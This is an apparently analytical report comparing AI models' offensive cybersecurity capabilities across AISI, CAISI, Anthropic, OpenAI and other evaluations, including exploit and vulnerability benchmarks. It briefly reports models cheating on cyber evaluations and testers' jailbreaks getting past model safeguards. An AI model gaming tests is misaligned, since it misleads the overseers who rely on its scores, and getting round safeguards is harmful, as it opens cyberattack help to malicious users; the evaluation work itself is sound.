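These scores do support a match. The Decoder reported that the gap on the expert tasks was within the margin of error. AISI usually gives each model five attempts per task, and all four percentages are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, or 105 attempts. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. Even if every attempt were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's lead would run from about −10 to +15 points. On the cyber range, both models completed about 22 of the 32 steps on average.

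Which model leads on the expert tasks depends on which AISI figure you use for Mythos Preview. It scored 73% in AISI's April evaluation, which would put it slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. The figure later fell to 68.6%, and it is unclear why. With either figure, both models were well ahead of GPT-5.4, and in July AISI described the two together as some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen.

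AISI's tests cover much more than the skill mentioned in the headlines, including unpacking disguised malware and stealing passwords. Axios' phrase, "finding and exploiting software bugs", described the tests more accurately than Willison's but still left out much of this work.

AISI ran both models itself, with up to 100 million tokens per run on the range, so the conditions were more alike than those behind most parity claims. Its simple harness may have suited one model better than the other. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so cheating may have affected this comparison.

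### The version of Mythos that AISI tested

The larger problem is that AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. On 13 May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, including results on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

| Range | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
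| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Not completed | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Chance could explain the lead on either range alone. The two leads together are stronger evidence, since two equally good models would produce a combined gap at least this large about 7% of the time. That is suggestive but does not meet the usual 5% threshold.

According to Epoch AI, the newer checkpoint was the one Anthropic had given its partners on 7 April. The spring evaluation therefore compared OpenAI's released model with a version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had improved on before launch. Schneier on Security called GPT-5.5 "as good as Mythos" in a headline on the day AISI published its new results, but linked to the older evaluation.

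Schneier on Security also pointed out that GPT-5.5 was generally available, but Axios noted that OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and gave vetted defenders a less restricted one. In six hours of work, AISI developed a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

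AISI's short tasks could not measure how much the models differed on long tasks. With only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

### Exploit development

Anthropic's best-known evidence of a leap is a test on Firefox 147. Mythos Preview received 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found earlier, and had to build an exploit that could read and copy a secret. It had five attempts per category, or 250 in total. Carlini and colleagues report that it built a working exploit 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. Opus 4.6 had built only two working exploits in several hundred attempts.

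Anthropic reports in the model's system card that almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two vulnerabilities, whichever category the model had started from. When Anthropic removed those two and reran the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older Claude models. Overall, it could exploit four distinct vulnerabilities, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences.

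The Firefox test shows a large advance over Anthropic's earlier models, but it cannot settle the parity claim because it did not include GPT-5.5. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up in May, has the same limitation in one of its three evaluations, where the published chart covers only Anthropic's models. That evaluation used 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Attackers had exploited all 12 after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit every contract, with simulated thefts worth $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

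The other two evaluations, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, do include GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, counting runs with and without reminders in the common harness, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 on none. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Both leads are larger than chance would explain.

Anthropic, which had an interest in the results, ran Mythos Preview itself on both benchmarks. On ExploitBench, however, every model used the same harness, an automatic checker scored the work, and the benchmark's developers verified Anthropic's records. That makes bias an unlikely explanation for a gap of 21 to none. The lead may be this large only on Chrome's engine. David Brumley, who co-developed ExploitBench, told Infosecurity Magazine that the same results would not necessarily hold for web applications. The lead was much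 smaller on ExploitGym, which covers more kinds of software.

Epoch AI's index of about fifteen benchmarks also put Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Their 90% intervals overlap, because GPT-5.5's runs from one to five months and Mythos Preview's starts at three. The index includes ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so it does not independently confirm their results. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

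### Finding vulnerabilities

The evidence on discovery is weaker. The closest thing to a test of both models comes from XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests (authorized attacks on a customer's software to find its weaknesses). XBOW's benchmark gives a model 80 actions to find a vulnerability in an old version of a real web application and prove that an attacker could use it.

In May, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. Three weeks later, Ford (2026) reported in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* that GPT-5.5 missed 44% fewer than Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 missed 100 vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview would miss 58 and GPT-5.5 would miss 56.

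XBOW does not say whether the two figures came from the same set of runs, so we can conclude little from the difference of two. In the May comparison, Mythos Preview needed fewer actions than GPT-5.5, though the gap was smaller than the one with Opus 4.6. The two articles also had different purposes. Ziegler was reviewing a model that Anthropic had invited XBOW to test before launch, while Ford was announcing that XBOW's product now included GPT-5.5.

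The ranking also depends on whether the budget is measured in tokens or money. Ziegler found Mythos Preview exceptionally accurate for the number of tokens it used. But Anthropic had said the model would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and at equal estimated cost it was no longer the best. SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* reported that GPT-5.5 did better "with a fixed token budget", which confuses tokens with money and reverses XBOW's finding for tokens.

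XBOW's results suggest that Mythos Preview's main strength is reading source code. It missed 55% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 when XBOW supplied the code for each website, compared with 42% fewer without the code. It also coped better than other models when it had only the code and no access to the running site. A model that matches Mythos Preview on live websites could therefore still be worse at searching a large codebase.

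Anthropic has tested its own models on that kind of search. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source projects, without describing any vulnerability. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes, nearly all in the two least serious of five grades. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in those two grades and took full control of ten fully patched programs. Both models had the same number of runs, so extra searching does not explain the difference. Anthropic again did not include GPT-5.5.

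Epoch AI was more cautious about discovery than about exploits. It accepted that Mythos Preview might be as good as an elite security researcher, but thought earlier models were already very good. The surge in published vulnerabilities after April could partly reflect the $100 million in credits that Anthropic had offered its partners. Epoch AI's main counterexample was curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools.

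Curl is a hard case for any model because the earlier tools may have left little to find. The curl result shows that Mythos Preview adds little to a program that has been well searched, but not how it would compare with GPT-5.5 on one that hasn't been. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which vulnerabilities mattered.

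### A verdict for each skill

| Skill | Main evidence | GPT-5.5 compared with the released Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Short security tasks | AISI's expert tasks | No clear difference, though AISI tested an early Mythos |
| Attacks on simulated networks | AISI's two ranges | Probably behind |
| Exploit development | ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Clearly behind |
| Finding vulnerabilities in live websites | XBOW's benchmark | About level, and better value |
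| Finding vulnerabilities in source code | Mostly tests of one model or the other | Unknown, possibly behind |

The headlines focused on the skill for which AISI's results were least informative. An accurate headline would have been "GPT-5.5 matches an early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's security tasks and on one simulated network."

Another weakness of the claim that OpenAI had caught up "within weeks" is that it counts from Anthropic's announcement. Ziegler's account implies that XBOW was testing Mythos Preview by about mid-March, so Anthropic had a working version several weeks before announcing it.

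### Has the lead changed hands?

OpenAI's next main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did catch up with Mythos Preview at exploit development. It was competitive on ExploitBench and solved more ExploitGym tasks than Mythos Preview had, though OpenAI ran Sol on a faster internal service. Z.ai listed Sol's results in mid-August, so OpenAI needed at most about four months to catch up on these two tests, less than the six-month low end of Anthropic's estimate.

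By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5, which it rated only modestly above Mythos Preview at skills such as exploit development. The next table combines scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, with figures from Irregular, Epoch AI and The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. CyScenarioBench is Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
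|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 78% | – |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 28.4% | 30.4% |
| CyScenarioBench | 28% | – | 36.7% | – |
| ExploitBench, new vulnerabilities | 5.5% | 39.0% | – | – |

Sol and Mythos 5 were about level on the two exploit benchmarks. The half-point gap on ExploitBench is negligible because published scores for Mythos Preview alone range from 57% to 69%, depending on who ran the test and how they scored it. The 1.9-point gap on ExploitGym could also be chance. Mythos 5 led by about nine points on CyScenarioBench, but the test has only 11 scenarios, so that lead equals roughly one scenario. Epoch AI had confirmed with Irregular that scores from different laboratories were comparable.

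Irregular rated Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. In its tests on current, real systems with no planted vulnerabilities, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, and GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe vulnerabilities that turned up. Sol's higher scores on the exploit benchmarks therefore don't imply an equal improvement at finding vulnerabilities.

GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September. It scored 12 points higher than Mythos 5.1 on ExploitGym, almost three times the 95% margin of error. OpenAI removed a six-hour time limit for its own models, but says this made little difference because they are fast. It labelled the Anthropic scores "Fable" but explains in a footnote that they come from Mythos, so the comparison is with Anthropic's less restricted model, which is the right one for a test of skill.

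Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the benchmark can't distinguish it from a stronger model. The score may also partly reflect memorization, since all 41 vulnerabilities were public. OpenAI tested for this with 20 vulnerabilities from June to August, and Astra's score fell to 39%. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because some of the new vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit fully. Astra still led Sol, although Sol's score of 5.5% is too low, since it reached 11.5% with fewer limits. OpenAI did not publish a score for any Anthropic model on the new set.

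On simulated networks, the evidence also favours OpenAI's newer models, since both Astra models completed AISI's hardest range and Mythos 5 did not. But Mythos 5 dates from June, and when Anthropic launched its successor, Mythos 5.2, it compared it with an OpenAI model using different tasks for each. OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic at exploit development by September, but it is still unclear how the November models rank.

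## Apply the checks across countries: Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI could settle part of the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic by running both companies' models. Comparisons between Chinese and American models are harder to judge, because few testers have full access to both and most of those who publish results have a stake in the answer. In the summer of 2026, two Chinese models drew most of the attention, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models. GLM-5.3 came closer, and its results supported headlines that reached opposite conclusions.

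### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment that used two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. The table combines CAISI's figures with the more exact percentages in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
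| ExploitBench, average score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, completed runs | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models on both tests. Its lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain because, with only 41 vulnerabilities, the margin of error on the eight-point difference could be as wide as 19 points. But Kimi K3 also got six steps further on the range, so it was probably the stronger of the two Chinese models.

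The institutes called their assessment preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests on it, and they estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone. That estimate therefore has a wider confidence interval than those for other models, which drew on more tests. The American models also ran without their filters, and The Last Ones has no active defenders.

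Irregular avoided the hosting problem by running Kimi K3 on its own machines. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short technical tasks, some involving browser exploitation. These results are compatible with the score of zero on ExploitBench, which requires a model to complete every stage of an attack on a heavily defended browser engine.

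Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggested that this could explain the weak exploit scores, because Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests and a model trained on Fable's answers would have seen few examples of exploit development. The scores fit that explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot AI had spent less effort on training for security work.

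### One table, two headlines

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The next table shows the cyber results from its model card. The card labels the last column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but the scores appear to be Mythos 5's.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 tasks | 36 tasks | 105 tasks | 181 tasks |
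| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 tasks | 70 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

The first row alone could support a report that a Chinese model had overtaken Anthropic's. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) said that GLM-5.3 had outperformed Mythos 5 "in a key cybersecurity benchmark" and called it the latest Chinese open-weight model claimed to be on par with leading Western models. The other rows show that GLM-5.3 was 24 points behind on ExploitBench and solved barely half as many ExploitGym tasks in six hours. Axios used the phrase "nearly as good" in its headline.

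The exploit results are a better guide than CyberGym to how the two models compare, because the CyberGym lead is within the margin of error and that test is nearly saturated. A model can also score high on CyberGym and still fail at exploit development. Kimi K3 was less than four points behind Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but the government testers found that it could not complete a single exploit on ExploitBench.

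On ExploitGym, Mythos 5 leads GLM-5.3 at both the two-hour and six-hour limits. GLM-5.3 solved fewer tasks in six hours than Mythos 5 solved in two. With the extra four hours, GLM-5.3 solved another 25 tasks and Mythos 5 another 66, which widened the gap. Z.ai used 869 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, so 105 successes is a rate of 12.1%.

The table also shows that GLM-5.3 can be well behind Mythos 5 and still be catching up fast. It came out only two months after GLM-5.2, but it more than doubled that model's ExploitBench score and more than tripled its ExploitGym totals.

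Z.ai seems to have copied some of the ExploitBench scores. Its figures for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 match those from the joint government assessment to the decimal place. An outside test of GLM-5.3 could show whether the difference in harness mattered.

### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

CAISI published the first major outside test on 17 September, in *CAISI's Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Cyber Capabilities*. CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model scored about 9.8 out of 16 in CAISI's ExploitBench test, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That is 61%, about 7 percentage points higher than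 Z.ai's own score, although both testers gave the model three attempts at each vulnerability. It is still 15 percentage points below the average for the leading American models in July.

Anthropic followed with its results for GLM-5.3 on 29 September. GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. This was the April model, not Mythos 5, though AsiaOne called it just "Mythos". Fasano and colleagues use the full name, as does Abdullahi (2026) in the headline *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, uses the looser term "Mythos-class", which readers could take to include Mythos 5.

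The task was to develop working attacks on software vulnerabilities, but AsiaOne doesn't list the vulnerabilities or say how many attempts were made. Without that number, nobody can tell whether 12% and 14% amount to a match. The next table shows what these percentages would mean for different numbers of attempts, if every attempt were independent.

| Attempts per model | 95% interval for Mythos Preview's lead | What it would show |
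|---|---|---|
| 100 | −7 to +11 points | Neither a lead nor a match |
| 1,000 | −0.9 to +4.9 points | A match to within 5 points |
| 2,200 | Just above 0 to +4 points | A small lead for Mythos Preview |

Several attempts at the same vulnerability are not independent, so the numbers actually needed would be larger. At such low success rates, a model within 5 percentage points of Mythos Preview could still produce about a third fewer working exploits.

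Results from Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the test of multi-stage attacks, came out at the end of October. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment. If the scenarios were equally hard, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. But the tests were not identical, and a harder set could account for part of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol had completed 7 of 11, and chance could explain its lead over GLM-5.3.

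According to Pogorelec, Irregular saw GLM-5.3 as following a progression that closed models began with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 was the first model to complete any of these scenarios, GLM-5.3 was at most about eight months behind closed models on long attacks when it came out.

The Japanese AI Safety Institute, a government body separate from the UK's AISI, published its own test on 30 October. GLM-5.3 at first averaged an implausible 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below the older GLM-5.2's 2.80. Staff read the records and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They then changed three settings in the harness that controlled how the model used its own earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37.

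| Japanese institute's ExploitBench results | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (of 16) | 8.34 | 5.22 | 3.37 |
| Vulnerabilities on which the model reached the top tier | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Vulnerabilities on which it reached at least the middle tier | 31 | 19 | 5 |

A tester who stopped after the first result could have reported that Z.ai's new model was worse than its old one. The corrected result has a smaller weakness, because the institute reran the two Chinese models with the new settings but reused its earlier score for Opus 4.8, which might also have improved with them. Even so, GLM-5.3's lead in the top tier is large and is consistent with Z.ai's table, which shows a 14-point lead over Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench.

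Running GLM-5.3 on the 41 tasks cost about $679, or just under $17 per task, according to 日本時事新聞. An ExploitBench run with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 12 attempts with GLM-5.3 for each one with Mythos Preview, which could outweigh a small difference in success rate per attempt.

### Why Anthropic's result looks closer to parity

Anthropic and CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with different models, which helps reconcile Anthropic's apparent tie (12% against 14%) with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was four months behind. Anthropic compared it with a model it had announced on 7 April. CAISI compared it with the leading American systems, which had improved since then.

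GLM-5.3 came out 4.2 months after Mythos Preview, so a model that exactly matched Mythos Preview in August would have been about four months behind the frontier. The news reports don't say which model CAISI matched with GLM-5.3, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out in April, about four months before GLM-5.3. If CAISI matched it with one of those two, Anthropic and CAISI found much the same level of skill and expressed it in different units.

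The published benchmark scores mostly support this reading, though the test settings differed.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, three attempts | 61% (CAISI) | 60–62% (public leaderboard) | 78% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 12.1% | 17.5% | 20.8% |
| Anthropic's exploit test | 12% | 14% | – |

The leaderboard range for Mythos Preview comes from its average scores, which gentic.news reports as 9.55 points without reminders and 9.90 with them. CAISI's earlier figure for Mythos Preview was slightly lower, at 57%. So GLM-5.3 was about level with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, somewhat behind it on ExploitGym, and well behind Mythos 5 on both.

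Mythos Preview may still be better than GLM-5.3 at producing complete exploits, the last and most dangerous stage. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on 7 vulnerabilities in the Japanese test, with one attempt at each. Mythos Preview did so on 18 in its main runs, but it had three attempts at each and typically succeeded in two of them. With one attempt at each, it would have achieved about 12. The difference between 7 and 12 out of 41 could be chance.

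Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was further behind, by 6 to 7 months, but used Epoch AI's broad cyber index. The results that place GLM-5.3 near Mythos Preview all concern exploit development. GLM-5.3 may be stronger at exploits than at other security work, which would fit Z.ai's account that training brought the largest gains in the later stages of exploitation.

### What each assessor stood to gain

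Z.ai had the most obvious interest in a high score. Its shares rose more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June, as KrASIA reported, partly because GLM-5.2 had come closer to the American models. A claim to have beaten Mythos 5 could have raised them further, though they fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement.

CAISI's stake in the American lead could bias it towards understating a Chinese model's ability, or towards overstating it, because a more threatening model strengthens the case for export controls. Anthropic's interests also conflict. It sells Mythos to defenders, so it gains nothing commercially by admitting that a free model is nearly as good. But it had justified restricting Mythos Preview by predicting that the model's abilities would spread, and a Chinese model at the same level bore out that prediction.

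That argument may explain why the post used Mythos Preview as the reference model, although Mythos 5 had been available to Anthropic since at least June. Fasano and colleagues wanted to show that the capabilities Anthropic had warned about in April were now in a model anyone could download. Mythos Preview was the right comparison for that purpose, but not for judging whether Z.ai had caught up with Anthropic. The post also reports that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models, a contrast that favours Anthropic's product.

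OpenAI had a similar interest, because it sells access to closed models and loses business when customers switch to free ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills are at or near the state of the art. His warning may have been right, but it is not evidence of how capable GLM-5.3 is.

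Irregular has business reasons to stay on good terms with the American developers who quote its tests. Its report gives both sides a result to cite, since an open-weight model set a record for its category but finished far behind GPT-6 Astra. Japan's institute has the least obvious stake of the five assessors, since the comparison included no Japanese company or model.

GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score offers a check on bias, because three of these assessors measured it separately.

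| Tester | Attempts per vulnerability | Average score (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 3 | 8.70 |
| CAISI | 3 | About 9.8 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 1 | 8.34 |

The US government's CAISI got a higher score from the Chinese model than its developer, Z.ai, reported. CAISI's score should have been lower if Z.ai had inflated its own or CAISI had held the model back. CAISI doesn't appear to have exaggerated either, since a Japanese score of 8.34 from a single attempt makes a score near 9.8 from three attempts plausible. Anthropic's 12% can't be checked this way because no one else has published results on the same task.

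### What testing across countries lacks

American and British testers can download a Chinese open-weight model, run it on their own machines and try private tasks on it without revealing them to anyone. To test the leading American models, Chinese testers have to send each task through the developer's service, where filters may block the work and the developer may keep a record of the task. As a result, most of the evidence on the gap between American and Chinese models comes from American and British testers.

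Liu and colleagues' tests at Fudan University are an exception, but they did not include Mythos Preview, and refusals by Opus 4.7 weakened the comparison. Z.ai does not say that it ran an American model on ExploitGym. To produce an equivalent of CAISI's assessments, a Chinese institute would need versions of the American models with their filters off, which OpenAI and Anthropic have little reason to supply.

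Testers also lack a shared set of private tasks, so for now each side has to take the other's private results on trust. Even a single company's private test can change from one model to the next, as Irregular's comparison with GPT-6 Astra shows. A third country's institute could run every model on a fixed set of new vulnerabilities and publish the results for each task, if both countries' developers gave it access.

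Foreign testers also need help setting up an unfamiliar model. The Japanese institute's first score for GLM-5.3 was less than a tenth of its second, and a tester with no older model for comparison might not have noticed anything wrong. Testers can guard against this by first reproducing some of the developer's published scores, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. A developer could do more by checking the tester's records before publication. But Z.ai might hesitate to help a foreign government show how well its model attacks computers, especially if the result could bring new restrictions.

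The tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 also went out of date within months, when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges. AISI's result is better evidence of a match with Mythos 5 than GLM-5.3's CyberGym score, because AISI had no model to sell and its ranges were hard enough to separate Mythos 5 from weaker models. But the result only covers attacks on networks, so it doesn't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro also matches Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities or developing exploits for a browser.

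## Decide whether equal scores mean that the labs are closer

Even if Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 at attacking networks, Moonshot AI may be no closer to Anthropic than it was a year earlier. A lab can match a rival's model because it is catching up, or because it trained for that one skill, learned from the rival's outputs or launched at a favourable moment. How strongly a match suggests that the gap is narrowing depends on how much more likely the match would be if the gap were narrowing than if it were not.

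### How far a match should change your mind

A narrowing gap here means that the follower's lag is shorter than it was a year ago. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of this, and then two labs' models match on a test. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

New probability = P × a / (P × a + (1 − P) × b)

P is the starting probability, a is the chance of a match if the gap is narrowing, and b is the chance of a match if it is not. The values of a and b in the table are invented.

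| Invented test | a | b | Before | After a match | After no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated public test | 0.9 | 0.7 | 50% | 56% | 25% |
| Hard private test | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% | 83% | 36% |

Most good models score about the same on the saturated test, so a match there was likely whether or not the gap is narrowing, and it raises the probability of narrowing by only six points. On the hard test, a match is five times as likely if the gap is narrowing as it is if the gap is not. A sceptic who started at 20% would move to 56% after a match on the hard test, but only to 24% after one on the saturated test.

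The last column shows that failing to match on a hard test is fairly weak evidence against a narrowing gap, since even a lab that is catching up would fail half the time. Kimi K3's poor results in July therefore did not show that Moonshot AI had stopped gaining.

Selective reporting makes a match nearly worthless as evidence. In an earlier example, a model that was slightly worse than its rival at everything had a 97% chance of leading on at least one of 16 independent benchmarks. If all you know is that a model led on at least one of them, b is 0.97, and a 50% probability rises to at most 51%.

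A lab that is always six months behind the leader will match each of the leader's models about six months after its release, so headlines about matches can keep appearing even if the gap never shrinks. A match after four months is evidence that the gap is shrinking only if earlier matches took longer. Overtaking the leader is much stronger evidence, because a lab with a constant lag would never do it.

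### Targeted training

According to the model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's base model, so it more than doubled the ExploitBench score in 59 days through post-training alone. A high score obtained this way is poor evidence that Z.ai could build a base model as good as Anthropic's.

If Z.ai had trained the model only for security work, its other scores should have barely moved. The model card shows large gains elsewhere.

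| Test | Skill | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Long programming tasks | 46.2 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| AutomationBench | Automating workflows | 26.2 | 48.2 | 45.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert knowledge and reasoning | 54.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| ExploitBench | Exploit development | 24.4 | 54.4 | 76.5 |

GLM-5.3 closed about four fifths of its predecessor's gap to GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE and on Humanity's Last Exam, but less than three fifths on ExploitBench. Security training alone cannot explain that pattern, but Z.ai chose the tests and may have trained for programming and long tasks just as deliberately.

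A comparison with Kimi K3 suggests that the security training also had a separate effect. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 the same score on its general index. Yet GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench. Since labs with similar general ability can differ widely in exploit development, matching scores in exploit development do not show that two labs are equally capable overall.

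GLM-5.2 may be better for judging Z.ai's underlying progress. CAISI noted that Z.ai published no cyber scores for it, which suggests that security was not yet a priority. CAISI estimated that Z.ai was about four months behind the frontier on cyber both in June, with GLM-5.2, and in August, with GLM-5.3. If both estimates are right, the extra training helped Z.ai keep pace with the frontier, which had jumped in April, but did not bring it closer. The estimates are too rough to rule out a change of a month or so.

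### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports the agencies' allegations that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, and that Moonshot AI had collected millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT models. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build models.

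A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The agencies' figures for how much text the companies took do not show how much it improved their models.

People close to the subject disagree about that effect. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters also noted that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries.

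A lab that depends on distillation can stay close behind the leader but can't overtake it that way. If the lab needs one month to collect a new model's answers and two months to train on them, it will gain any ability it learns this way at least three months after that model's release. It also cannot copy a solution that the stronger model never produces.

Labs can get past this limit by combining distillation with practice. When software can check automatically whether an exploit works, a model can try many times and learn from its successes, even if no existing model could have shown it how to write the exploit. GLM-5.3 seems to have benefited from this. Its ExploitBench score was about 14 points above CAISI's July result for GPT-5.5 and about 16 points above the July result for Opus 4.8. The testers used different settings, but gaps of that size are hard to explain if GLM-5.3 only imitated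 those models.

So a lab that starts by distilling could plausibly lead at a skill where success is easy to check. Leading overall would be harder, because it also requires skills like choosing which experiment to run, where automatic checks help little and a good model's answers are more valuable. GLM-5.3 has not led at exploit development either, since Mythos 5 scored higher, at 78%.

Distillation also explains some matches better than others. If Anthropic's filters keep exploit development out of the answers a rival can collect, as The Decoder suggested, a match in exploit development is better evidence of a lab's own work than a match in ordinary programming. Distilled programming skill could still have made the lab's own practice at exploit development more effective.

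Future restrictions could show how much distillation matters. Michael Kratsios argued in April that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The September advisory suggested that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If such measures work and Chinese labs then fall further behind, distillation was probably important, but if the measures work and the lags stay the same, the labs had other sources of progress.

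### Unreleased models and release dates

Labs can have stronger systems than the ones they sell, so scores for public models can understate the leading lab's capabilities. CAISI's July report compared Mythos Preview, which only partners could use, with Opus 4.8, which was generally available. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench against 38% for Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private programming test, it scored 80% against 61%. Judging Anthropic by Opus 4.8 would have placed the company about 19 points too low on both tests.

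Followers also hold models back, and a change in either side's release habits can look like a change in the gap between the labs. Suppose a follower always releases an equal model six months after the leader finishes its own. If the leader used to release at once but now waits two months, the lag between public releases falls from six months to four, even though the labs are no closer.

Something like this may have happened in 2026. The public waited two months after Mythos Preview for a model of its class, while Z.ai planned to withhold GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks. An analyst who leaves out restricted models could therefore find a shorter lag even if both labs progressed at a constant pace.

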